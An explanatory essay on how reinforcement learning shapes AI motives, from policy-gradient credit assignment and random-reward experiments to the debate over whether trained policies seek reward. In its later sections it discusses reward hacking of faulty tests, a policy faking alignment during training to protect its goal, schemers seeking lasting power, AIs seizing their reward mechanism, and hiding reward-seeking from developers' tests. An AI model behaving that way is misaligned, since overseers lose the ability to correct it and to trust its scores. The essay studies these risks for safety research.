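|---|---|---|---|
| Red door | 50% | 73% | 99% |
| Red object, not a door | 50% | 62% | 91% |
| Door, not red | 50% | 62% | 91% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The designer rewarded reaching a door, but the update strengthened the response to red just as much. *Credit assignment* is the step in training that determines which parts of past behaviour a reward strengthens, and here those parts included everything that accompanied the reward.

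The two weights got equal shares only because of how I set up the features. If the network represents redness as 2 instead of 1, the same reward raises w_red by 1 and w_door by 0.5. The policy then approaches a red object 88% of the time and a door that isn't red 62% of the time. The reward function and the training episodes are the same in both cases. Only the network's representation of its observations differs, and no record of rewards would include that.

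More varied training can separate the features. Suppose that after the first update in the table, the policy approaches a red object that isn't a door and gets a reward of −1. Only w_red changes, falling from 0.5 to about 0.12. The policy now approaches such objects 53% of the time, and it still approaches doors that aren't red 62% of the time. A reward of 0 would have changed nothing, because plain REINFORCE makes no update after an attempt that scores 0.

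### How PPO and GRPO keep the same structure

Most practical methods subtract a *baseline* from each reward, roughly the reward that the policy usually gets. The difference, called the *advantage*, replaces the reward as the multiplier. Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise in the updates and lets an attempt that scores 0 have an effect. It doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all outputs sum to 1 and so the average of ∇log π is zero.

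Two algorithms common in language-model training, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), differ in how they estimate the advantage. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, class both as policy gradient methods. PPO usually trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return, and compares what happened with the prediction. It also reuses each batch of samples for several updates, and tracks how far an action's probability has moved since the batch was collected:

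ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

It then maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, where A is the advantage and "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. At the first update ρ is 1, so the gradient is A ∇log π, which is REINFORCE with a baseline. Once a favoured action's probability has risen by more than the fraction ε, often 0.2, that sample no longer raises it.

GRPO does not use a critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two responses out of eight are correct, and correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct responses get an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong,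 every advantage is zero and, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes, there is nothing to learn from that group.

Language-model training often adds a penalty for drifting from the model it started from. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the objective as scaled expected reward minus a measure of the distance between the new policy and the old one. The penalty changes what the algorithm maximises, but reward still acts as a multiplier on the outputs the model happened to produce.

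Credit assignment in this setting is crude. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are short pieces of text. In the standard set-up described in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), every token in a response receives the same reward. If a model makes a pointless detour and then gets the right answer, the update strengthens the detour too. Over many samples, this effect cancels out only if detours are equally common in right and wrong answers.

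Shang and colleagues give a general formula for how an update redistributes probability among outputs, in a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients. Each output changes its own score by its current probability times its advantage times a factor for the size of its features. Other outputs also change that score to the extent that they share features with the output, which is how red objects gained from red doors.

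Because each push is proportional to the output's current probability, training can reinforce a common mediocre output faster than a rare excellent one. For example, a mediocre output with probability 0.3 and advantage 0.2 gets a push of 0.06, nearly 70 times the push of 0.0009 that an excellent output with probability 0.001 and advantage 0.9 gets. Shang and colleagues prove that this imbalance can stall training for an arbitrarily long time, and that giving the wrong reward to sufficiently improbable outputs makes almost no difference to a training run of fixed length.

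### Reinforcement schedule or statement of value?

Turner also concludes from these mechanics that a reward function is better understood as a reinforcement schedule, a plan for which behaviour to strengthen, when and by how much. He considers it a different kind of thing from a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes according to how good they are.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for putting trash in a can. The reward strengthens whatever computations in the network led to the action, perhaps ones that recognise trash and others that steer towards it, though it is natural to read the 1 as a measure of how good it is to have the trash put away. On this account, a designer should ask which computations a reward will strengthen in a particular network, rather than look for a reward function that would be safe to maximise.

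Turner's chief example is reward shaping, which means rewarding progress as well as success. A designer might give the robot a reward of 0.1 for touching a piece of trash, even though nobody thinks touched trash is valuable. The designer does this because a robot that never touches trash will never put any away, and so will never receive the larger reward.

The example is a good argument against reading each reward as a value, but a weaker one against reading the whole reward function as a ranking of policies. Potential-based shaping changes the individual rewards without changing that ranking, so the function can still express what the designer wants even when the individual rewards don't.

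Designers choose rewards to express goals. They usually reward a coding model when its program passes the tests because they want working programs. In their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto warn against using reward to teach an agent how to reach a goal, because the agent might then achieve subgoals without achieving the goal itself. That advice presupposes that reward is meant to specify the goal.

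I think these views conflict less than they first appear to. We can call the reward function an objective, meaning that it expresses what its designers want, and still accept that it affects the policy only through reinforcement, which strengthens particular computations in the network.

### What goes wrong when means are rewarded as ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines the danger Sutton and Barto warned about. Its first example is Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that treats eating vegetables as her goal will keep cooking them, when she might prefer a healthier ice cream.

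The formal example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where its reward is 0. From there it can try to reach an intermediate state, where its reward is −1 per step. One more move takes it to the goal, where it receives a large reward M and returns to the common state.

Suppose, for illustration, that M is 100 and the agent needs 98 steps on average to leave the common state. A full cycle then takes 100 steps and earns 99, or 0.99 per step. Now suppose the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 because it is on the way to something good. Completing the cycle then earns 105 in 100 steps, or 1.05 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The best policy by the designer's reward is to stay there forever, which earns −1 per step by the true reward, the worst possible score.

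Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed amount of mixing between a state's reward and its value, however slight, if M is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. The theorem covers only this example, but they expect a similar problem wherever the goal is hard to revisit and some step towards it is easy to revisit. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because an agent can't collect the shaping bonuses repeatedly by staying still.

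The mixing can come from ordinary reward learning, in which people compare short clips of behaviour and a model infers the reward. People tend to prefer the clip that ends in a promising position, but a standard method assumes that they judge only the rewards within each clip. If every comparison is between single steps from the same state, and people choose as the paper assumes, then with unlimited data the reward that the method infers is actually the value of each state.

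In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the game Montezuma's Revenge using a reward function learned from people. The agent climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. The learned reward was high as the agent went up the ladder. Training would have strengthened staying on the ladder whether or not the agent wanted reward, so the behaviour can be explained without assuming that it did.

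### Behaviour that training never samples

A policy gradient can only strengthen actions the policy takes. As with the rooms that DQN never reached, a reward the model never receives can't affect what it learns, however large that reward is.

Clay and colleagues tested how much the starting probability matters. They rewarded language models for producing one line of film dialogue, and varied how likely each model was to produce it before reinforcement learning began. They first trained one version of each model on examples that included the line and another to avoid it, and left the rest unmodified. All the models in the table belong to Qwen, Alibaba's family of openly released models.

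| Model | Unmodified: before → after | Trained on the line: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |

All the models trained to avoid the line stayed at 0.00%. The largest unmodified model also learned nothing, since it never produced the line, while a model that began at 3.5% became nearly perfect. If a model samples eight responses per group, the chance that a group contains at least one success is about 25% at a starting probability of 3.5% and about 4% at 0.48%.

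Rewards for partial success helped. When Clay and colleagues scored outputs by how few edits would turn them into the target line, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. They also trained a model on a single problem from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, which it initially solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the right answer raised this to 10.2%. Adding credit for each of five milestones in the solution raised it to 92.2%.

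Clay and colleagues conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviour that the original model almost never produces. That seems too strong, because both models already succeeded 0.5% and 3.9% of the time. When the researchers first suppressed the correct answer to 0.00%, training with the detailed reward left it at 0.00%, although the model relearned some of the intermediate steps. They had also built the detailed reward around a known solution to one problem, which designers can't usually do.

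Partial credit can make results worse, as Marklund's example suggests. For the film line, the model that had trained on the quote did worse with the edit-distance reward than with the all-or-nothing one, probably because near misses already scored well. Shang and colleagues similarly found that rewarding partly correct outputs can hurt when the model is noticeably more likely to produce those than fully correct ones.

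In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) started from a task that their 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved. The model had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of one of its ten branches, each ten nodes long. They tried a version of GRPO and three methods meant to help when success is rare. One of these, VinePPO, assigns credit to each reasoning step by restarting the model before and after the step and comparing how often it succeeds. If it never succeeds from either point, the difference is zero. The model scored zero on the task after training with each of the four methods, though with each it learned to solve a smaller graph that it had solved about 20% of the time before training.

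Training succeeded when half the problems were made easier, using graphs with five branches of length five. The model learned to solve those, and then the large ones, with no change to the algorithm. Other easy problems didn't help. With two-branch graphs in the mixture, the model often explored just two branches and stopped, even when there were ten. With branches of length two, it learned to look up the answer directly and showed no sign of backtracking. Both habits earned reward on the easy graphs, so training strengthened them, much as it strengthened the response to red. These results are for one small model, and Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own versions of several of the methods that failed.

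The same limit applies to cheating. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty graders, whether a model learns to exploit a grader's error depends on whether its existing habits lead it to that error. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B resisted learning to cheat even after researchers primed it to cheat, while Qwen models of a similar size did not. If a model doesn't cheat during training, the reason may only be that it never came across the exploit.

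### Training on random rewards

If rewards come from a coin toss, they are independent of the output, so the average update is the average reward times the average of ∇log π. The average of ∇log π is zero, so in theory random rewards should not push the policy in any particular direction.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems, and that Llama and OLMo2, an openly documented model, improved little or got worse.

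*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to clipping, which the calculation above leaves out. With ε at 0.2, a token whose probability is 0.02 can rise only to 0.024 before clipping stops its sample from raising it further. A token at 0.9 never reaches its limit, because that limit would be 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping could therefore favour what the model already tends to do, and this model tended to reason by writing code, which was correlated with correct answers. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that the bias is too small to explain the gains. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, even though that model almost never used code.

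Contamination is another explanation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so many of the problems were probably in Qwen's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved performance steadily, random rewards gave unstable results, and inverted rewards made performance collapse rapidly.

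Memorised problems can't be the full explanation, however, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, got large gains on synthetic problems. They compared two saved versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pre-training and one from shortly afterwards, when it had begun training on more selected material. In 16 paired runs, both versions trained on identical stored responses and random rewards. When the responses came from the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. When they came from the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively.

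Random rewards give an average push of zero, but chance can still move a single run a long way. In a separate test, the later version gained 26.8 points on average from random rewards, mostly because four of its eight runs rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions from the same stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three.

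The effect of random rewards also depends on the prompts. Clay and colleagues trained an OLMo 3 model on random rewards using only 100 mathematics prompts. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge and instruction-following barely changed. With 10,000 varied prompts, all three collapsed. For Qwen, the narrow set of prompts reproduced the original gains, but a broad set mostly didn't. Clay and colleagues suggest that common responses collect more reward by chance. That can't be the full explanation, because a rare response gets a larger push each time it is rewarded, and the two effects cancel on average.

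*Checking the Checkers* treats the dispute as open, because the studies use different models, prompts and clipping. Whichever side is right, a rise in the score after training on a reward isn't enough to establish that the reward taught the model what it was meant to teach. Training the same model on random rewards is a useful control.

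## The argument that trained policies will not pursue reward, and the replies

The update rule shows how each reward changes a policy, but not what the policy will pursue, if anything, after millions of such changes. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argued that a trained policy will not primarily pursue reward. Critics replied that Turner had underrated how strongly training favours policies that do, and in 2025 he withdrew one of his arguments.

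### Three claims under one title

The essay listed two claims. Turner later said that it had contained three:

- Reward is not, by definition, what a trained policy pursues.
- In realistic settings, reward functions do not represent goals.
- Systems trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily pursue the reward signal.

The claim about definitions follows from the difference between "optimised for" and "optimising for", but people still dispute it. Turner recounts questioning the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio after a talk in which Bengio seemed to say that trained policies will by default maximise reward in new situations too. One reader suggested that Bengio had meant the aim of the training process, not of the policy. Turner doubted this, though he adds that Bengio later appeared to retreat from the stronger claim. This is only Turner's account of the conversation.

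Turner has softened his claim about reward functions and reinforcement schedules. In the version on the forum LessWrong, he concludes that reward is "not an optimization target at all", which is hard to reconcile with learning algorithms designed to increase reward. In a later version, he claims only that reward doesn't automatically describe the trained system's values.

The claim about trained systems is a prediction, and most of the later debate has been about it. Turner writes in his summary that agents "will not" come to value reward primarily, but in a heading he writes that they "probably won't". One commenter would have written that they won't *necessarily* do so, a claim that is much easier to defend.

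In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. A model-free policy chooses actions without using a learned model of its environment to predict their results. He had expected his main lessons to hold more widely, but acknowledged that the choice of algorithm might matter.

### From credit assignment to motives

Laid out as premises, the argument for the prediction runs as follows:

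1. A reward affects a policy through credit assignment, which makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, mostly by building on computations the policy already performs.
2. While a policy is learning a task, those computations are mostly about the task. A robot putting trash in a can is processing where the trash is, and nothing about the button its trainer presses to reward it.
3. Training therefore builds motives about the task, such as a tendency to seek out trash, before it builds any about reward.
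4. By the time the policy understands where its rewards come from, it judges plans by the motives it already has. Pressing the reward button puts no trash in the can.
5. Pressing the button would also strengthen the habit of pressing it, at the expense of those motives. A policy that foresees this has a reason to leave the button alone.

Turner concludes that reward will not be the policy's main motive, though it may be a minor one.

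The opening premise comes from the mathematics of the update. Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as a general statement, because training also creates new computations, as it does in an image classifier that starts out as random numbers.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that the computations are mostly about the task, and no theorem supports that premise. Turner illustrates it with an evening out for pizza. The taste of the pizza triggers a reward in your brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led you there: that it would be fun to see your friends, that the shop is nearby, that you should take a bite when the slice is close to your mouth. None of these thoughts is about reward. But Turner also describes going out one evening thinking how rewarding the pizza will be. Credit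 assignment then strengthens that thought, and enough such evenings could turn you into someone who cares about reward for its own sake. The result of training therefore depends on what the learner was already thinking.

When asked why a policy wouldn't think about reward early in training, Turner asks in return why a robot working in a blue room wouldn't put trash away because doing so leads to the wall being blue. The comparison is fair if the policy has no concept of reward. It fails once the policy has one, because the wall is blue whatever the robot does, while expecting reward helps the policy tell a good plan from a bad one.

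Turner grants that some people care about reward. In a footnote, he guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure were the brain's reward signal, a reward optimiser would make the same choice. Turner doesn't think pleasure and reward are the same, and says he doesn't know how they are related.

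### Selection for reward and for whatever accompanies it

A common objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should eventually produce policies that seek reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for whatever accompanies reward. If reward comes exactly when the policy reaches a red door, as in the earlier maze, a policy that seeks reward has no advantage over one that seeks doors or red things.

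This reply assumes that reward matches success at the task exactly. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pointed out in the discussion below the essay that the two almost always differ slightly, because graders make mistakes. When people supply the ratings, a policy can nearly always do slightly better by predicting which answer they will rate highest than by working out which is best. Christiano therefore expects gradient descent to favour policies that choose actions for their expected reward, once those policies understand enough about the world to do it well.

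Suppose that 95 of 100 coding tasks have sound tests and the other five have tests that reject every correct program. A policy that always writes correct programs scores 95, while one that works out what the tests will accept scores 100. Both get the same reward on the 95 sound tasks, so any pressure towards thinking about the tests comes from the five faulty ones. Even on those five, the policy has to try a program that passes the faulty tests before an update can strengthen whatever led to it.

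Turner's answer relied heavily on this need for exploration. Christiano replied that a policy doesn't need unusual exploration to run into a grader's mistakes, because ordinary training is full of them. He also asked why the argument wouldn't rule out things that gradient descent does learn. Early in training, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could have relied only on crude statistics about which words occur together, yet gradient descent led it to represent what words mean. Christiano asked why gradient descent couldn't lead a policy to think about reward in the same way.

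Turner answered that GPT-3 was trained with supervised learning, in which each update pushes the model directly towards the correct output, whereas reinforcement learning gives no such direction. He added that a maze policy has to represent the maze, because turning right is correct if the exit is on the right and wrong if there is a wall, but nothing similar forces it to represent a number stored in the computer that trains it.

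That seems right for a maze with a faultless reward, but it doesn't apply to the five faulty coding tasks, where the policy can't tell which program will earn the reward without some idea of how the tests work. This dispute therefore depends more on how often a grader is wrong, and how easily the policy could notice, than on anything general about reinforcement learning.

However, training often includes *regularisation*, a pressure towards simpler or smaller networks, which could favour a policy with a slightly lower score. Christiano called a higher score a strong reason to expect one policy over another, but agreed that this wasn't a theorem. Turner objected to his calling it a "mechanistic" explanation, because it gives a reason to expect a result without describing the steps that lead to it.

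### What evolution is evidence for

Turner's other reply to the selection argument is that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing creatures that pursue it. This counterexample shows that selecting for something doesn't always produce agents that pursue it, but it doesn't show how often the inference from selection to goal is wrong.

Christiano thinks the counterexample is also less clear than it looks. People have a fairly strong desire for descendants who do well, and he expects further selection to strengthen that desire, bringing human motives closer to what evolution selects for.

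The discussion also compares a trained policy with a single human brain instead of with a species. Turner believes that people acquire values such as caring about dogs through reinforcement learning during their lives, and that these values lead them to avoid stimulating their reward circuits directly. Christiano considers this weak evidence, because reward doesn't seem to be the only thing that shapes human motives. The fear of death and the wish for one's children to succeed don't seem to him to be learned from an internal reward. If such motives are partly inborn, they may explain people's lack of interest in reward, which would then be little evidence of what learning from reward does.

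Another participant replied that a system can have built-in parts and still be a reinforcement learner. He gave the example of the brainstem, which regulates the heartbeat without learning how. He accepted that his wider account of the brain is a conjecture. The dispute can't be resolved without knowing much more about how people come to want things.

One difference between evolution and the training of language models seems more important than any of these. Our distant ancestors had no concept of reproductive fitness, so selection could not strengthen thoughts about it. A language model has already been trained on text about reward before its first reinforcement-learning update. Evolution is therefore a better analogy for small agents trained only on mazes than for language models.

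### Would a policy protect its goals from reward?

The last premise in Turner's argument is that a capable policy would prevent reward from changing its motives. He gave Christiano the example of an agent that has been trained with a reward of 1 for each raspberry. It comes to a maze that contains a blueberry worth 100. If the agent understands its own training, it can predict that getting the blueberry would make it pursue blueberries and collect fewer raspberries. It therefore stays out of the maze and never receives the reward that would change it.

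One commenter objected that an agent able to predict the update could also predict the reward, and would go for the blueberry. This is true of an agent that chooses actions by predicted reward, as some model-based methods do, but Turner's argument is about policies that don't choose actions this way.

A more awkward problem is that the same desire to protect a goal can lead to the opposite behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues describe a policy that wants raspberries but takes the blueberry during training. It knows it is being trained, so it earns reward to stop training from changing its goal, then goes back to raspberries when training ends.

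The right prediction seems to depend on what an update strengthens. If training keeps or discards whole policies, a policy survives by scoring well on everything, including things it doesn't care about. If training strengthens the particular thoughts that led to a rewarded action, a policy can preserve its motives by collecting reward only for what it already wants. A gradient update is closer to the second case. But if the policy took the blueberry because it thought "this will get me more raspberries in the long run", an update might strengthen that thought and leave the goal of getting raspberries unchanged.

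The premise therefore gives some reason to think that reward won't become the policy's final goal, but much less reason to think that the policy will stay away from reward. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that an AI would probably want control of the reward button anyway, to prevent updates it didn't endorse. He classed this as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. If a system took over its reward mechanism, we would still have to find out whether it was seeking reward or something else.

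The premise also requires that the policy not press the button by accident before it can foresee the consequences. If it does, credit assignment will make it more likely to press the button again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can predict what pressing it would do.

### Researchers as a second layer of selection

While a learning algorithm adjusts one policy at a time, researchers try out many architectures, settings and training methods and keep those that produce high-scoring policies. One reply to Turner is that these researchers are aiming for reward, whatever the policy itself pursues, and may keep selecting until they find methods that produce reward maximisers.

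The person who made this point in 2023 predicted that a maze policy trained with Dreamer would look more like a maximiser of its reward function than one trained by researchers who only wanted a policy good enough to study. Dreamer is an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy partly on experience simulated with that model. The prediction rested on the fact that Dreamer's developers worked hard to get high scores across many tasks. Turner agreed that selection by researchers was worth pointing out, but thought it was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward.

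Researchers, like the learning algorithm, select for whatever accompanies a high score. On a single benchmark, this could be almost any habit that suits it. Fewer habits are useful across many different tasks, and anticipating the grader might be one of them. Turner made a related point in the essay itself. If a curriculum includes both solving mazes and writing sonnets, thoughts about reward could gain strength from every task, while maze-solving habits gain only from mazes. He added that seeking reward is just one of the motives that could lead a policy to do all the rewarded tasks.

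Developers also look at more than scores. They usually try to remove cheating when they notice it, so they are less likely to keep reward-seekers that are easy to catch. Their choices can therefore work against the kind of policy that the learning algorithm favours.

### What language models know before reinforcement learning

Turner had argued that reward-seeking would have to appear early in training to become a system's main goal, and that systems wouldn't know about reward that early. People, similarly, learn to value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. In 2022 he wrote that starting from a pretrained language model would change the computations present at the beginning of reinforcement learning, but he hadn't tried to analyse how. In 2025 he concluded that this undermined his argument, because a language model begins reinforcement learning with a concept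 of reward, so the training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

To see what difference this makes, we can add a third feature to the small policy that learned to approach red doors. Its two existing features are whether an object is red and whether it is a door. The new feature is 1 if the policy expects the grader to reward approaching the object and 0 otherwise. We assume that this expectation is always right, that all the weights start at 0 and that the step size is 1.

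| What the policy approaches | Reward | Weight on red | Weight on door | Weight on expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A red door | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A red object that isn't a door | −1 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A grey door that the grader scores wrongly | −1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

After the red door, all three features receive equal credit, as Turner's reply to the selection argument would suggest. Each later mismatch between an object's appearance and its reward weakens one of the other two features and leaves the expectation of reward unchanged. The policy now approaches an unfamiliar grey object 62% of the time if it expects a reward for doing so, but approaches a red door only 56% of the time if it doesn't.

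A maze network with no concept of reward lacks the third feature, the expectation of reward, so training cannot strengthen it. For a language model, the example shows only that training could strengthen this feature. I assumed that the policy's expectation of reward was always correct and influenced its decisions, whereas a real model might know what graders like without using that knowledge when it acts.

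Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models have the concept and partly because they were trained on many stories in which clever AIs chase reward. A model that sees itself as a clever AI might do the same. He also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to. But he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimiser unless somebody sets out to make one. He has specified what sort of published result would prove him wrong, and a result showing only that a model games its tests wouldn't count.

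His claims about definitions and reward functions don't depend on what language models know, and he stands by both.

### Three families of equally fit motives

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) tries to work out which motives can earn the same reward. It treats a trained AI as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, computations that influence what the AI does. A pattern is *fit* to the extent that the behaviour it causes increases the pattern's influence. For instance, a pattern that makes the AI grab nearby trash gains influence if grabbing trash earns reward. A *motivation* is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular result.

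The model's main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. Higher reward gives the patterns that produced it more influence on the AI that the developers eventually deploy. A motive's fitness depends on where its object stands in this chain of causes. Suppose an AI wants a high reward number in the log files. If it can edit the files without changing the reward used in training, it will do that and gain no influence. If it can't, its best option is to pass the tests, which raises both numbers and makes the motive fit.

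Wanting to write correct programs is not maximally fit if some tests are wrong, because a policy could earn more by passing those as well. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three families of motive that could all earn the maximum:

| Family | What it pursues | Example | Behaviour after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Influence on the deployed AI, or a close cause of it | High reward on the current task | Probably keeps doing what training or evaluation would favour |
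| Schemers | Something that this influence makes possible | Paperclips in the long run | Seeks lasting power, which is useful for most long-term goals |
| Mixtures of narrower drives ("kludges") | Different things in different situations | Passing tests when there are tests, pleasing the reward model when there is one | Depends on the drives, and may resemble behaviour in training |

The reward-seeker is one kind of fitness-seeker, and in the model, training favours some other motivations just as much. This supports part of Turner's reply to the selection argument. But the model also supports Christiano's point about imperfect graders. When the reward is flawed, training doesn't favour the simple wish to do the task well as much as it favours reward-seeking. A mixture of task-related drives can earn the maximum reward only if some of those drives exploit the flaws.

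Developers can narrow this gap by fixing the grader. They can also instruct the model during training to do whatever the grader actually rewards, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. A model that exploits a faulty test after being told to pass it by any means is following instructions, so the training doesn't favour disobedience.

Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" to summarise how an AI responds to different situations, without claiming that it corresponds to any particular mechanism in the network. You could describe any behaviour this way by listing enough narrow drives, which is the bottle-cap problem again. The description is useful only when a short list of motives predicts what the AI does in situations where nobody has observed it yet.

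They also don't expect real AIs to be maximally fit, partly because many models never try the cheats that would raise their reward. Higher fitness makes a motive more likely, but an AI could still end up with a less fit motive if that motive was likely enough to begin with.

### Reward on the episode, return on the action and influence in deployment

"Seeking reward" can mean several things. Mallen distinguished some of them in *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The types are idealised, and he expects real systems to mix them.

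A model that seeks *reward on the episode* wants a high score on the current attempt. An episode here is a set of actions that share a reward, and it need not match one conversation. If developers reward such a model for a piece of code and then separately reward it for admitting to any cheating in that code, the coding and the confession are different episodes, so the model has no reason to lie in the confession to protect its score for the code.

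Joe Carlsmith draws the boundary of an episode by what the training process responds to. In *Two concepts of an episode*, part of his report on scheming, he considers a company that wants long-term profit and rewards a model now for actions that look likely to produce it. The model might learn to pursue either the immediate reward or long-term profit. Carlsmith counts long-term profit as a goal that reaches beyond the episode, even if training favours it, because the gradients don't respond directly to later profits.

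A seeker of *return on the action* cares only about the discounted return from its current action onwards, which is what strengthens that action. If there is one reward at the end and no discounting, as is common with language models, every action in the episode has the same return. The two types of seeker then behave identically, and training can't favour one over the other. They behave differently if developers score actions individually. Suppose an early action could help a later one, lowering its own score by 1 and raising the later score by 3. If training strengthens each action only by its own score, a seeker of return on the action won't help, but a seeker of reward on the episode will, because the episode's total rises by 2.

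Mallen suggests that this selfishness could be useful for safety, since taking over a company's computers would require many actions that depend on one another. He doesn't rely much on this argument, because actions that gained control of the reward system could easily reward the ones that had helped. He also thinks the motive is less plausible when an action is a single token, which leaves little room for calculation.

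A seeker of *influence in deployment* wants to be the pattern that shapes what the deployed AI does, and will give up reward to achieve this. Clipping in PPO might favour this motive slightly, because it limits how much an enormous return can strengthen an action. A pattern that takes risks to get such returns may therefore end up with less influence than one that pursues influence directly. The developers' choices probably matter more, because they decide what to deploy partly on evidence that does not affect the reward.

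Mallen's *honest test* could separate this type from the others. Developers truthfully offer the AI full control of its reward in an isolated environment and see what it does. An AI that seeks reward on the episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers will then refuse to deploy it. An AI that seeks influence should decline, because it wants to be deployed. The test works only if the AI believes the offer. If developers train against the behaviour they see, they might just teach a reward-seeker to distrust such offers.

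This is why Redwood Research treats removing visible reward-seeking as risky. If a developer keeps training until the honest tests no longer detect reward-seeking, the model may have stopped seeking reward, but it might equally have learned to seek deployment or to hide its reward-seeking.

It is also unclear what a reward-seeker does when nothing is grading it. It might always act as if it could be in training, however unlikely that seems. Training slightly favours this policy over one that stops seeking reward when it mistakes a training task for real use. But this pressure is weak if training tasks never look as realistic as real use. The model's other motives would then have more influence when it was confident that nobody was grading it.

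### What would decide between the families

All three families can earn the maximum, so which one training will produce can't be predicted from their scores. Mallen and Shlegeris list other considerations, which favour different families. Schemers and fitness-seekers each have a single aim that works in every situation, which might be simpler for a network to store than hundreds of separate drives. There are many more possible long-term goals than ways of seeking fitness, so if training picked at random among all the goals that earn the maximum, it would usually produce a schemer. But a schemer has to work out repeatedly that earning reward serves its further goal. Training never makes use of that goal, so that part of the reasoning might disappear, leaving a policy that pursues reward for its own sake. Narrow drives are the quickest to run because they need no reasoning about training.

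How these balance depends partly on facts that researchers can measure, such as how varied the graders are. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, one drive for each may be enough. But if new kinds keep appearing, a policy with narrow drives will repeatedly lack the right one, while a policy that works out what the grader rewards can adapt at once. Each time this happens, training should shift influence towards the more general motive. A useful experiment would therefore give a model an unfamiliar task where it knows what the grader rewards but has had no chance to form a habit.

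Another question is how much the order of events in training matters. Suppose a model tries a crude cheat early on and developers penalise the cheat several times. The model may never try cheating again, even where a subtler cheat would succeed. If training usually works like this, Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their account of training won't be much help, and researchers would have to follow the sequence of updates, as Turner recommends. Researchers could test this by training copies of the same model on the same tasks in different orders and comparing how they behave in new situations.

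Ajeya Cotra, whose work on how training could lead to an AI takeover is among the work criticised in this debate, has described evidence that would change her mind about what training selects for. In an appendix published on Cold Takes, she proposes starting with a capability that a pretrained model clearly has, such as recognising red. Researchers then choose a reward that should favour using that capability, such as a reward for approaching red objects, and predict that the model will do something else, such as approach purple ones. Successful predictions in many different domains would be good reason to think that the inductive biases of gradient descent can outweigh selection for reward, but a few successes on small tasks would be much less persuasive.

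A model might also cheat because training has changed what it believes rather than what it wants. If it loses reward for refusing to hardcode answers to a faulty test, it could conclude that its developers want hardcoded answers, while still trying to please them. Researchers could test this by convincing the model that the developers don't want hardcoded answers. A model that was only mistaken should then stop hardcoding, whereas a reward-seeker should continue if it still expects the grader to accept the answers.

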